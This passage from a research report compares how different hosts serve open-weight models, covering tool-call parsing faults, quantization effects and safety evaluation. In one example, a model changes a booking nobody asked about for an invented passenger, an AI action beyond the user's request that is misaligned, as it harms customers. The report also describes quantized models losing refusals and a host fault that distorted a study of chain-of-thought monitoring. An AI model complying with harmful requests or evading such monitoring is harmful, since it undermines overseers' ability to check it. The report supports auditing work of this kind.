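vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how far the serving stack alone can lower these scores. A contributor ran the verifier on Kimi K2 0905 with vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official API. Most requests that should have produced a call ended in plain text.

To find the cause, he built the prompt outside vLLM and sent the finished text straight to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template. A Kimi prompt should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template adds this marker only when it receives a particular option. As a security measure, vLLM dropped any option that the template code did not explicitly name, including this one. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as loose text instead of answering.

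A second template fault affected conversations containing earlier tool calls with an empty message. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list's programming notation into the prompt.

The third fault was in the parser. Kimi labels each call in the form `functions.search:2`. When a conversation contained labels in another style, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`. The parser required the full stop, so it discarded these otherwise correct calls. Moonshot's official API avoids this by rewriting old labels before they reach the model.

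Moonshot corrected the template, and the contributor ran the test again:

| | Official API | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls made | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The F1 score after the repairs was 83.57%, within the range of the official API's repeated runs. It could have been at most about 33% before the repairs because the host had made so few tool calls.

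The remaining 318 calls failed because the model called tools not included in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents this with a constrained decoding component called the Enforcer, but vLLM had no equivalent.

Other serving software has had similar problems. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) separates failures of NVIDIA's Dynamo software from those of the underlying model or engine. Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 probes on the released version, and NVIDIA attributed 21 of these to parsing faults or timeouts. On the development version it failed two, neither because of Dynamo. However, gpt-oss-120b failed 14 of 48 probes on both versions, and NVIDIA attributed 12 of those to the model, the engine or undetermined causes, so better parsing would not fix all of them.

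Faults can also last for months. *fix* (alexeldeib, 2026), a change proposed to vLLM in May, reports that when a customer required Kimi K2.6 to call a tool, vLLM steered the model toward a generic format that the Kimi parser could not read. The discussion includes six failed requests to a host, Weights & Biases. In three, the model called a tool although the customer had forbidden it, and in two it made no call although the customer had required one.

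### Wider checks from Moonshot and MiniMax

In April 2026 Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. The company then found a large gap between its own API and other hosts on another benchmark, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread. The new verifier has six checks:

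| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Wrong sampling settings |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Broken image input, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (exam questions with images) | Errors in how the host prepares images |
| AIME 2025 | Faults that appear only in long answers, including some from quantization |
| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong time or with invalid arguments |
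| SWE-Bench (repairing real software) | Faults in long tasks with many tool calls |

Moonshot has not released its SWE-Bench test, which needs a special environment. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA chips each, which is affordable for a host but not for most customers.

The pre-verification step takes much less compute. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a version that sends a one-line prompt with one setting, such as temperature, at a value Moonshot does not allow. A compliant host must reject the request. Hosts have reasons to disagree with this rule. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* explains that the company uses Moonshot's recommended values as defaults for Kimi K2.5 but lets customers change them. A host with this policy would fail the check, even though customers who keep the defaults get the intended settings.

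Fireworks also says the tool-call test has a gap because it runs only with the model's reasoning turned off. Its engineers saw continuing instability when K2.5 combined reasoning with tool calls. In one fault, the model stopped mid-reasoning on about 1% of requests and never made the tool call. Fireworks fixed it by blocking the end-of-answer token during reasoning.

MiniMax's verifier uses Moonshot's F1 measure, but its test is much less noisy. Repeated runs on stable hosts never scored below 98.2%, so MiniMax sets the threshold at 98%. In January 2026, GMICloud scored far below that, at 81.4% for MiniMax-M2.1. The verifier also checks whether the model answers in the right language, which depends on top-k, a setting that limits sampling to the k most probable tokens. On vLLM, M2.1 passed this check 90% of the time with top-k set and 60% without it. The language scores seem to come from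 few prompts, as almost all are multiples of ten. MiniMax's tables named other hosts until February 2026, but later tables cover only its own deployment.

### OpenRouter's data from real traffic

*Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) describes how OpenRouter has checked every tool call in its customers' real traffic since August 2025. It tests whether the call is valid JSON (a text format for exchanging structured data), whether it names a tool that the customer offered, and whether its arguments match that tool's schema. By October 2025 the company had checked billions of calls and found that hosts differed considerably more than standard benchmarks suggested.

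That month OpenRouter introduced Exacto, an option that sends requests only to selected hosts. A host could qualify only if its tool calls were accurate, it made them at a normal rate, and few customers had blocked it. OpenRouter chose the hosts by hand for five models.

Auto Exacto replaced this list in March 2026 and applies by default to requests with tools. It reassesses hosts about every five minutes on speed, tool-call errors and benchmark scores (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*). A host that is an outlier among those serving the same model goes to the back of the queue.

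OpenRouter finds outliers using the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. For example, if five hosts had error rates of 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.5%, 1.8% and 8.0%, the median would be 1.5%. Their distances from it would be 0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 6.5 points, so the median distance would be 0.3 points. The last host would be more than 20 times that far from the median. It would be only about two standard deviations from the mean, because its own error rate inflates both the mean and the standard deviation.

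This rule compares hosts only with each other. If most of them run the same faulty parser, the median will be poor and none will look unusual. For benchmark scores, OpenRouter now sets a baseline from roughly the first 21 days of testing a model and flags hosts that score two standard deviations below it. Fixing the baseline prevents the threshold from drifting, but hosts tend to have the most faults in those weeks, so the baseline may be too lenient.

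OpenRouter switched several popular models to the new system on 10 March 2026 and published the first results two days later. The tool-call error rate fell from about 8% to about 1% for GLM-5 and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. It fell by 80% for GLM-4.7 and by 16% for DeepSeek V3.2, whose score on the airline benchmark also rose from 69% to 74%. These improvements did not require any host to repair anything, which suggests that a few hosts had been causing most of the GLM errors. The first results covered only two days, and the mix of requests may also have changed, but the effect seems to have lasted. In December 2026 OpenRouter reported a drop from 4.1% to 1.1% across all models in the system.

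The published error rate covers only requests in which the host returned at least one structured tool call, so it leaves out requests where the host returned none. OpenRouter can record a call that leaks into the message as text, but does not count it as invalid. In the first vLLM test, 30 of the 248 calls were invalid, an error rate of 12%, while about a thousand expected calls were missing. To detect missing calls, an auditor also has to check how often each host calls tools.

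OpenRouter blames most of the differences on parsers, usually in the inference engine. Oliva writes that the company has seen no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls. Clark writes that it does not believe any of its hosts has ever intentionally reduced quality. The vLLM and NVIDIA cases support the claim about parsers. The claim about intent is harder to support with this data, because a host could substitute another model and still return valid calls.

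OpenRouter also has a commercial interest in the answer. It makes money by connecting customers to these hosts, which numbered more than 80 by August 2026 according to Contrary Research's *OpenRouter* (2026), and Clark describes them as long-term partners. The company shows hosts its findings privately and lets them respond before it publishes full datasets, which probably gets faults fixed faster. It now publishes error rates and benchmark scores for individual endpoints, but outsiders cannot check its broader conclusions without the underlying records.

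### Limits of these checks

Moonshot AI competes with the hosts it tests. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the new results and promotes the official API as much better at tool calls. But the company also gave Fireworks a perfect schema score, published its test script, and helped fix vLLM, which its competitors use.

A more serious problem is that Moonshot compares hosts with its official API, which includes the Enforcer and rewrites old labels, so a host can load exactly the published checkpoint and still score badly. The Endpoint Accuracy Index avoids this by using a reference deployment instead.

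As with public benchmarks, a host could tune its software to the 2,000 test requests that anyone can download. Moonshot could detect this by comparing scores on the public and private halves of the test, but every test sends the private requests to the host, which could save them. None of these sources reports a host doing so.

Real traffic is much harder to prepare for, but it differs from host to host. Oliva notes that one host may mostly serve users of the coding tool Kilo Code while another gets requests from a demonstration app with very different tools. To correct for this, OpenRouter gives large customers less weight, compares hosts within a single app, and checks that the schemas are similarly complex. These corrections are not enough for a clean comparison, so it also runs benchmarks.

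A valid tool call can still be wrong. In one of OpenRouter's airline tests, Llama 3.1 8B made a call to change a booking the customer had never mentioned, for an invented passenger named John Doe. The call was well formed and matched the schema, so it would have passed all three of OpenRouter's checks.

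## Does lower precision explain the differences?

Lower precision probably explains few of the large accuracy gaps between hosts, though customers who get poor answers often suspect quantization. Hosts do have a reason to quantize, given the savings that SemiAnalysis measured. More often, lower precision makes a reasoning model write longer answers, which customers pay for. How much longer depends on the model and the quantization method.

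### Accuracy at 8 and 4 bits

The largest controlled study is by Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*. They converted all three sizes of Llama 3.1 to three formats and ran more than 500,000 evaluations. The FP8 and INT8 versions had 8-bit weights and activations, while the INT4 version had 4-bit weights and kept its activations at 16 bits. On the harder of two sets of academic tests, the converted models kept these percentages of the BF16 score:

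| Model size | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 101.2% | 101.5% | 96.1% |
| 70 billion | 100.0% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| 405 billion | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |

The scores above 100% are noise, because the smallest model scored close to chance on two of the six tests. On the easier set, the 8-bit versions kept 99.75% of the original score on average and the 4-bit versions 99.36%.

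Earlier studies had found much larger losses. One reported that the 405-billion-parameter model lost 10 points in INT8, but Kurtić and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.7 points by tuning the conversion. Red Hat, where all five researchers work, blames the poor reputation of quantized models on badly tuned conversions, overly sensitive tests, and models that react to small changes in the chat template (Red Hat, 2024). Red Hat produces quantized models, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

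However, an independent test of a newer model gave a similar result. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) compared versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of agentic coding tasks. A 17-gigabyte 4-bit version matched the 55-gigabyte BF16 original. But a 1-bit version scored about as well as random guessing on GPQA Diamond, and it did worse when it reasoned for longer.

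Results from commercial endpoints are similar. The three FP4 endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash that Artificial Analysis found in line with the reference scored between 97.2% and 104.2% of the reference score, and an FP4 endpoint for Muse Spark Open scored at least 99.5% of a BF16 reference. The index could fail to detect losses as small as those in the table above, but it would detect a loss of 20 points.

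DeepSeek V4 Flash gives another reason to doubt that lower precision explains the differences. In the scores Moustafa reproduced, its hosts ranged from about 70% to 90% on GPQA Diamond, even though its expert weights are natively FP4. The lowest-scoring hosts may have compressed other parts of the model, but the FP4 label alone can't explain their scores.

### Longer reasoning at the same accuracy

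Two versions of a model can get the same score while writing quite different text. Kurtić and colleagues compared the answers of the quantized Llama models with those of the originals. For the smallest model in INT4, the answers scored 0.58 out of 1 on a measure of shared words and 0.94 on a measure of shared meaning. Some of this difference would also appear between two runs of an unchanged model, for the reasons given earlier. Rewording does little harm, but lower precision can also change how much a reasoning model writes.

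In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) measured how much quantization increases the average number of reasoning tokens in three reasoning models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They converted the weights to INT4 and INT3 by several methods, then compared each version with the BF16 original on mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. A rise from 10,000 tokens to 11,200, for example, would be a 12% increase.

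The simplest method, round-to-nearest, rounds each weight separately, as in the worked example in the first section. The others take more care to preserve the model's behavior, in some cases by running sample text through it. The results for two Qwen3 models in INT4, averaged over six reasoning benchmarks, were:

| Conversion method | 4B model: accuracy | 4B model: reasoning tokens | 30B model: accuracy | 30B model: reasoning tokens |
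|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | −11.3 points | +42.5% | +0.8 points | +43.0% |
| AWQ | +0.7 | +8.2% | −0.7 | +14.4% |
| GPTQ | −0.9 | +12.0% | −0.2 | +3.7% |
| HQQ | −1.8 | +6.0% | +2.5 | +3.9% |
| ParoQuant | +0.4 | +4.7% | not reported | not reported |

The larger model with simple rounding shows the problem most clearly. It lost no accuracy but used 43% more tokens, so a benchmark that reported only scores would have missed the increase.

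Accuracy differences of a point or two in this table mean little, because Lian and colleagues used just 100 questions from most benchmarks and the full 30 from the AIME. They set the temperature to zero to remove random variation, but some remains, as the first section explained. The token increases are more convincing because they appear across almost all methods and benchmarks and grow at lower precision. At INT3, the 4-billion-parameter model used between 24.5% and 292% more tokens, depending on the method.

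Longer answers can cancel the speed gained from quantization. If a 4-bit model produces each token 1.25 times as fast but writes 1.28 times as many tokens, it takes 1.28 ÷ 1.25 = 1.02 times as long. Lian and colleagues measured nearly the same ratio on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, where the small Qwen model took 285 seconds in BF16 and 292 in INT4. A customer who pays by the token is also charged for the extra tokens, and benefits from the host's saving on each token only if the host lowers its price.

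Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. They gave an original model and its 3-bit copy the same partial answers and compared the probabilities for the next token. The probabilities were close for numbers and mathematical symbols, and differed most where the original was already undecided, often where a model might write "Wait" or "Alternatively" and start a new line of reasoning. Rounding errors made the 3-bit copy choose such words more often.

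Some of the extra reasoning reduced accuracy. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 72 of 500 mathematics problems wrong in BF16 and 265 wrong after one 3-bit conversion. In 139 of the 265, it found the right answer while reasoning but did not give it as its final answer, compared with 19 of the 72 in BF16. When the researchers made words of hesitation less likely, answers became 12% to 23% shorter on average, mostly without losing accuracy. Making random words less likely had no consistent effect, so the difference supports their explanation.

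These large effects came from aggressive compression. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, accuracy and length both stayed close to the original.

### Changes in the kind of error

In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026) looked for changes in the reasoning itself. They ran five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at 32 bits, 16 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format. Each version answered 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, for 30,000 answers in total. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then sorted the answers by the quality of their reasoning.

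For the smallest model, the share of wrong answers that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% at 32 bits to 78% in NF4. Almost no errors remained in which one early mistake carried through the rest of the reasoning, but that result is doubtful because a second AI judge agreed with none of the labels in this category. The step-skipping category has problems too, since the paper's example of a wrong answer there is that a car traveling at 60 mph for 2.5 hours covers 150 miles, which is correct.

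The main finding concerns "hollow" answers, which are correct but leave out the reasoning needed to check them. The paper's conclusion describes an increase under NF4, but its figures show a decrease. In the smallest model, hollow answers fell from 32.0% to 19.2%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they fell from 29.9% to 13.8% at 16 bits and hardly changed in NF4, so 4-bit rounding cannot have caused the drop. The researchers' claim that small models are more affected is not clearly supported either, since neither of the 7-billion-parameter models they tested changed significantly. The study gives a reason to examine reasoning as well as scores, but it is weak evidence that quantization makes reasoning worse.

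### An audit of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash

All of these researchers ran models on their own machines. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a post in the Substack newsletter collectgarbage, tested endpoints that customers pay for. The auditors pre-registered the audit, fixing the main question and definitions before they collected the data.

The audit covered two models. Z.AI released GLM 5.2 in FP8, and other companies later converted it to FP4. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash for FP4. For each model, the auditors compared the developer's own endpoint with two FP4 endpoints from other hosts. They ran each of 30 hard mathematics problems three times, which gave 90 answers per endpoint.

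On GLM 5.2, Z.AI's endpoint solved 88 of 90, and the two FP4 endpoints solved 82 and 85. The auditors also divided the total bill for each endpoint by the number of problems it solved. Relative to the developer's endpoint, the results were:

| Model and host | List price for output | Cost per solved problem | Typical length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, DeepInfra | 32% lower | 11% higher | about 6% longer |
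| GLM 5.2, Parasail | the same | 40% higher | about 7% longer |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepInfra | 36% lower | 33% lower | within 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AtlasCloud | the same | 15% higher | within 3.5% |

A few runaway answers account for most of the extra cost. The auditors defined a runaway as an answer that reached the limit of 65,536 tokens without a usable result. Parasail had two, which made up 27% of its bill, and each cost about 16 times as much as an ordinary answer. Without them, its average cost per request was 1% above Z.AI's. AtlasCloud's extra cost came from one runaway.

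A rough calculation for DeepInfra leads to the same conclusion. With a price 32% lower, answers 6% longer, and 82 problems solved instead of 88, its cost per solved problem would be 0.68 × 1.06 × 88 ÷ 82 = 0.77 times Z.AI's, or 23% lower. The endpoint's three runaways probably turned that saving into an 11% premium.

The rate of runaways was the audit's primary outcome, and the difference was not statistically significant. All five runaways on GLM 5.2 came from FP4 endpoints, but five is too few to rule out chance. If DeepInfra and Z.AI were equally prone to runaways, the probability that all three would come from the same provider is 2 × (½)³ = 0.25. For Parasail's two runaways, it is 0.50. A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 would require at least six runaways from one provider and none from the other.

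The choice of problems also favored the developers. The auditors kept only problems that the developer's endpoint had solved on a first attempt. During this screening, Z.AI's endpoint ran away on 4 of 45 candidate problems, and the auditors dropped all four. Without the screening, runaways might have occurred on both sides, so the 11% and 40% premiums are not reliable estimates of how much extra a typical customer would pay.

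The difference in typical length is better supported. It compares answers to the same problem and uses the median, so a few extreme cases hardly affect it. The 95% interval for DeepInfra's GLM 5.2 endpoint excluded equal length, while Parasail's just reached it. A statistical test of whether two endpoints have the same output distribution (explained in a later section) also rejected equality between Z.AI's endpoint and each FP4 endpoint. It did not reject equality for either V4 Flash endpoint.

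These results show that the GLM 5.2 endpoints differ, but they do not prove that precision is the reason. A host's template or inference engine could also change the output. DeepInfra served both models, and only its GLM 5.2 endpoint differed from the developer's, so a general fault at DeepInfra is less likely.

Customers who check for longer answers can be misled by the reported count of reasoning tokens. For GLM 5.2, the FP4 hosts reported only about 58% of the reasoning tokens they returned, although their counts of total output tokens, which determine the bill, were accurate.

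### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Kurtić and colleagues and Artificial Analysis compared accuracy, so neither would have detected an answer that was correct but 7% longer. The audit and the work by Lian and colleagues also found fairly small changes in accuracy when the 4-bit conversion was done well.

Larger models also tend to lose less accuracy at lower precision. Lotfi and colleagues found that a 3-bit conversion cut the mathematics score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 85.6% to 47.0%, while a 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points on average across all the benchmarks. Hosts mostly sell much larger models, so results from small ones exaggerate the likely harm. But large models can still be affected, as GLM 5.2 was despite its 744 billion parameters.

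Training for low precision seems to help more reliably. Lian and colleagues compared ways of converting the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to INT3. The version with quantization-aware training reached 68% accuracy with 9,500 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 73% and 8,500 for the original. Every version converted without such training did worse. This fits the audit's contrast between V4 Flash and GLM 5.2. However, conversion after training does not always cause a noticeable loss. GLM-5.3 Flash, whose official weights are FP8, and Qwen3.8 27B both kept their accuracy at 4 bits.

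The effect of task length is harder to assess. In the auditors' pilot, the same GLM 5.2 endpoints gave answers of normal length to easy problems. Umans' *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* argues that small errors accumulate in long coding sessions, where each step depends on the previous ones. Umans, a model host, offered an FP4 version of GLM 5.2 to volunteers for four days in summer 2026. NVIDIA had published five benchmark results for the converted model, all within a point of FP8. Users were delighted by the speed at first, but several later reported more mistakes or reasoning that broke down, and Umans withdrew the model.

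The volunteers knew which version they were using, and the description had warned them to expect lower quality, so this was not a controlled test. Migdał's result is also evidence against the argument, since the 4-bit Qwen model matched the original on Terminal-Bench, which involves agentic work. Coding sessions that last for hours may still reveal problems that this benchmark does not, but nobody has yet shown this with a blind comparison.

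Lotfi and colleagues report that quantized models hesitate too much. In the audit, however, the runaway answers from GLM 5.2 contained fewer hesitation words than normal answers, 0.40 per thousand tokens compared with 1.24 at Parasail. The model seems to have got stuck repeating itself, but there are too few examples to tell whether quantization caused this.

Finally, most tests are too small to detect rare failures. Runaways in 3% of answers could easily raise a customer's bill noticeably, but a sample of 90 answers would contain only about three. The auditors would have needed about twice as many answers to expect six runaways, and considerably more for a good chance of a significant result.

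### What the label "FP4" leaves out

OpenRouter's precision label gives little beyond the number of bits. The formats NVFP4 and MXFP4 are both called FP4, and both represent each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, multiplied by a scale factor. In MXFP4, each block of 32 weights shares a scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4 has a scale for every 16 weights and allows values between powers of two, so it can fit each block more closely. In an example from NVIDIA that Umans reproduces, allowing scales between powers of two cut the average squared rounding error from 0.72 to 0.08.

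The label also does not specify which parts of the model use 4 bits. The NVFP4 version of GLM 5.2 rounds the weights and activations in most of the expert layers but keeps the attention layers and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, at higher precision. Another host could compress the cache and use the same label. Compressing more parts can greatly reduce accuracy. In results from Lotfi and colleagues, the smallest model stayed close to its original mathematics score of 85.6% with 4-bit weights, but fell to 66.4% when the activations and cache were also 4-bit.

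Customers also can't see how the conversion was done. Methods such as GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Lian and colleagues kept the method and number of bits the same but replaced Wikipedia text with worked mathematics solutions. The average accuracy of an INT3 model rose from 28% to 65%, and its reasoning became less than half as long.

Even a statement that the developer trained the model for low precision can leave doubt. Umans points out that GLM-5 had 4-bit training only during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and not during the later reinforcement learning, as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 did.

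Hosts may also label the same weights differently. In the audit, DeepSeek's own V4 Flash endpoint was labeled FP8 and the other two endpoints were labeled FP4. Since the official checkpoint combines FP4 expert weights with FP8 calculation, all three hosts could have loaded the same file.

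## Differences in safety behaviour, and their effect on safety research

Developers of open-weight models often publish safety evaluation results, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Companies that build on a hosted endpoint and researchers who study the model through one may rely on those results. The benchmarks and tool-call checks described so far measure correct answers and valid calls, so they do not show whether the safety results still apply to the hosted model.

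Quantization, a hidden system prompt or a safety filter can change a model's safety behaviour without much effect on its ability to solve problems. Very few studies directly compare hosts of the same open model, so most of the evidence concerns one of these causes at a time.

### Refusals after quantization

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a quantized model that keeps its quality scores also keeps its safety behavior. The study took six models of up to about 7 billion parameters and compared 45 quantized versions with the 16-bit originals, or with the most precise copies available. Eleven versions were quantized to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, two of the conversion methods from the previous section. The other 34 used GGUF, a format popular for running models locally, at about two to eight bits per weight.

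Quality here meant how closely the answers matched reference texts and how coherent they were. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, social bias, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition:

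| Model | Conversion | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
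| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A team that tested quality first, and safety only if something looked wrong, would probably have approved all nine.

The refusal rate hardly changed in many other versions. According to the AI model that judged the answers, it moved by at most 2.7 points in the 16 GGUF versions with five or more bits and in the six 4-bit GGUF versions, although one of the 4-bit versions failed Kadadekar's full set of checks. The AWQ and GPTQ versions also had 4-bit weights, so the number of bits alone can't explain their losses. The conversion method seems to matter more, as it does for accuracy and answer length.

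The evidence on truthfulness and bias is weaker. Kadadekar calculated the correlation between each quality measure and each safety measure across the versions of each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some of the six models and negative in others, so a quality score can't serve as a general guide to truthfulness or bias. But chance would produce the same pattern. If quality and safety were unrelated, each correlation would be as likely to be positive as negative, and all six models would agree only 2 × (½)⁶ = 3% of the time. The mixed signs therefore do not show that quantization made any particular model less truthful or more biased.

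The size of the refusal losses also depends on the counting method. With the AI judge, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, both smaller than in the table. On one version of Mistral 7B, the judge and a simple search for refusal phrases differed by 65 points. The overall finding is more stable than the exact numbers. When a second AI judge relabeled 11,470 answers, every hidden danger stayed in the same category.

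The implications for hosted models are less clear. The 1-billion-parameter Llama lost more than 60 points when quantized with AWQ or GPTQ, while the 7-billion-parameter Mistral lost 12 to 16. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to larger models. The study also did not test FP8 or FP4, which many hosts list. It does show that a safety test of the original weights can't replace a test of the quantized copy.

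In versions that refused less often, the remaining refusals tended to be longer and to begin in more varied ways, which could help auditors. An index built from four such features flagged all ten problem cases (the nine in the table and one near miss) and marked 23 of the 45 versions as low risk. Kadadekar chose the index's thresholds on these same versions, so auditors would need to recalibrate it before using it on a commercial endpoint.

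### Tracing an evaluation to an endpoint

A published evaluation is useful to a host's customers only if they can connect it to the system they are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls this connection a chain of custody. It reviewed the public documentation of 13 companies, seven developers and six hosts, for three pieces of information:

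- the specific version of the model that the developer evaluated;
- an identifier, visible through the API, for the version that the endpoint is serving;
- a clear account of when a change in behavior leads to a new evaluation or narrows the claims of an old one.

None of the 13 companies met the full criterion. Open-weight models have an advantage on the first point because a developer can identify the evaluated checkpoint by its file hash. But if a host's endpoint returns only a model name, nothing in its response links the served model to that checkpoint.

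The paper also reports four small probes of deployed models. In the most relevant one, behavior varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model. Another examined answers that steer a user toward something safer without refusing, which a simple count of refusals would miss. The third found differences between languages within a single deployment. The last repeated prompts over 30 days under settings meant to remove randomness, and behavior still varied over time.

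These probes illustrate a problem but do not measure how common it is. According to the paper, nobody can cleanly attribute the variation to a cause, because no public record links each deployment to an evaluated version. The DeepSeek V3 endpoints might have differed in checkpoint, precision, system prompt or filter. In the 30-day test, changes in batch size could also have altered answers even if the host had updated nothing.

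In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a different sample of nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to match an API reply to the evaluation of the version that produced it. One person scored the documents and a co-author then checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable. The finding that there was no complete match is less debatable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

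DeepSeek's API kept the name `deepseek-chat` for 19 months while the open model behind it went through ten documented releases. Groq's documentation describes automatically redirecting requests for older Llama models to newer ones. In either case, a researcher who reused the same model name could have tested two different models without changing any code.

Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model it served. Replicate identified each deployment by a content hash and kept earlier versions available, so a researcher can request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link in their sample. However, the hash comes from Replicate, so customers still have to trust that the company is running the files it names.

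### Filters and instructions around the weights

A host can serve the exact published weights of an open model and still change its responses by adding content filters. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can respond differently on the two services. If the filter blocks harmful requests, the endpoint may look safer than the published weights, and a customer who moves to another host will lose that protection.

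*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible case of censorship added outside the model. The researchers asked several models about Taiwan's sovereignty through OpenRouter. Sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max returned HTTP 400 errors, which indicate a rejected request, and the researchers concluded that a filter had stopped the prompts before they reached the model. DeepSeek R1's censorship seems to come from training instead, because it also appears in smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The study used only cloud endpoints, so it could not fully separate restrictions in the weights from restrictions added by a service.

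The largest reported gap comes from a closed model. In June 2026 an independent researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through OpenRouter and through Google's API. A panel of AI graders found harmful compliance in 57% of cases through OpenRouter and 12% through Google's API. This was one person's test of one model, and the evidence pointed to instructions or policies outside the weights but did not rule out different weights.

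### How a faulty endpoint affected a paper on DeepSeek-R1

When safety researchers study an open model through a host, a fault at the host can look like a property of the model. This seems to have happened with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), a NeurIPS paper, examined the text that models write before they answer. Many researchers hope to detect harmful intentions by monitoring this chain of thought, which works only if the text is readable. The paper reported that R1 and two other open models often lapsed into nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters, then gave a coherent final answer. Their reasoning became less legible on harder questions. When the researchers cut off the reasoning where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the models were somehow using the nonsense.

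The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and rarely seen anything like this. The examples looked like the output of a badly configured server. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran the paper's code on another host.

The original experiment gave R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, without the answer choices, and ran each question three times. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores for less readable text. OpenRouter had sent all of these requests to a host called Targon, which no longer offered R1 by the time of the rerun. Only Azure and Novita did, and Azure's replies often lacked a final answer, apparently because the model ran out of room. The main rerun therefore used Novita alone:

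| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No answer from Novita scored above 5 for illegibility. In the original run, 60 answers scored 7 or higher, and 42 of those were wrong.

The accuracy figures matter because legible reasoning alone would not show which host was at fault. Novita could have served an altered model that happened to write more clearly. If all 300 answers are independent, the increase in fully correct answers is only about one standard error, so it could be chance. The 11.5-point fall in incorrect answers is about three standard errors. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Some of that gap may come from choosing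 questions on which Targon had done badly, but the overall results still point to a fault in Targon's endpoint.

The precision labels did not distinguish the two hosts, since both served R1 at FP8 as far as nostalgebraist could tell. The paper's author, who writes online as Jozdien, recalled that some hosts had returned legible reasoning during the original work, but had avoided those hosts because their labels indicated quantization.

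The rerun does not show what was wrong at Targon. It also had no official reference, because DeepSeek had stopped offering R1 through its API. The published weights are still available, so running them on known hardware could show how legible the model's reasoning should be.

### Which of the paper's claims remain

Jozdien found the rerun convincing, agreed that bad inference setups had contaminated the results, and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jozdien added that running capability tests on several hosts would have been better than relying on OpenRouter's labels.

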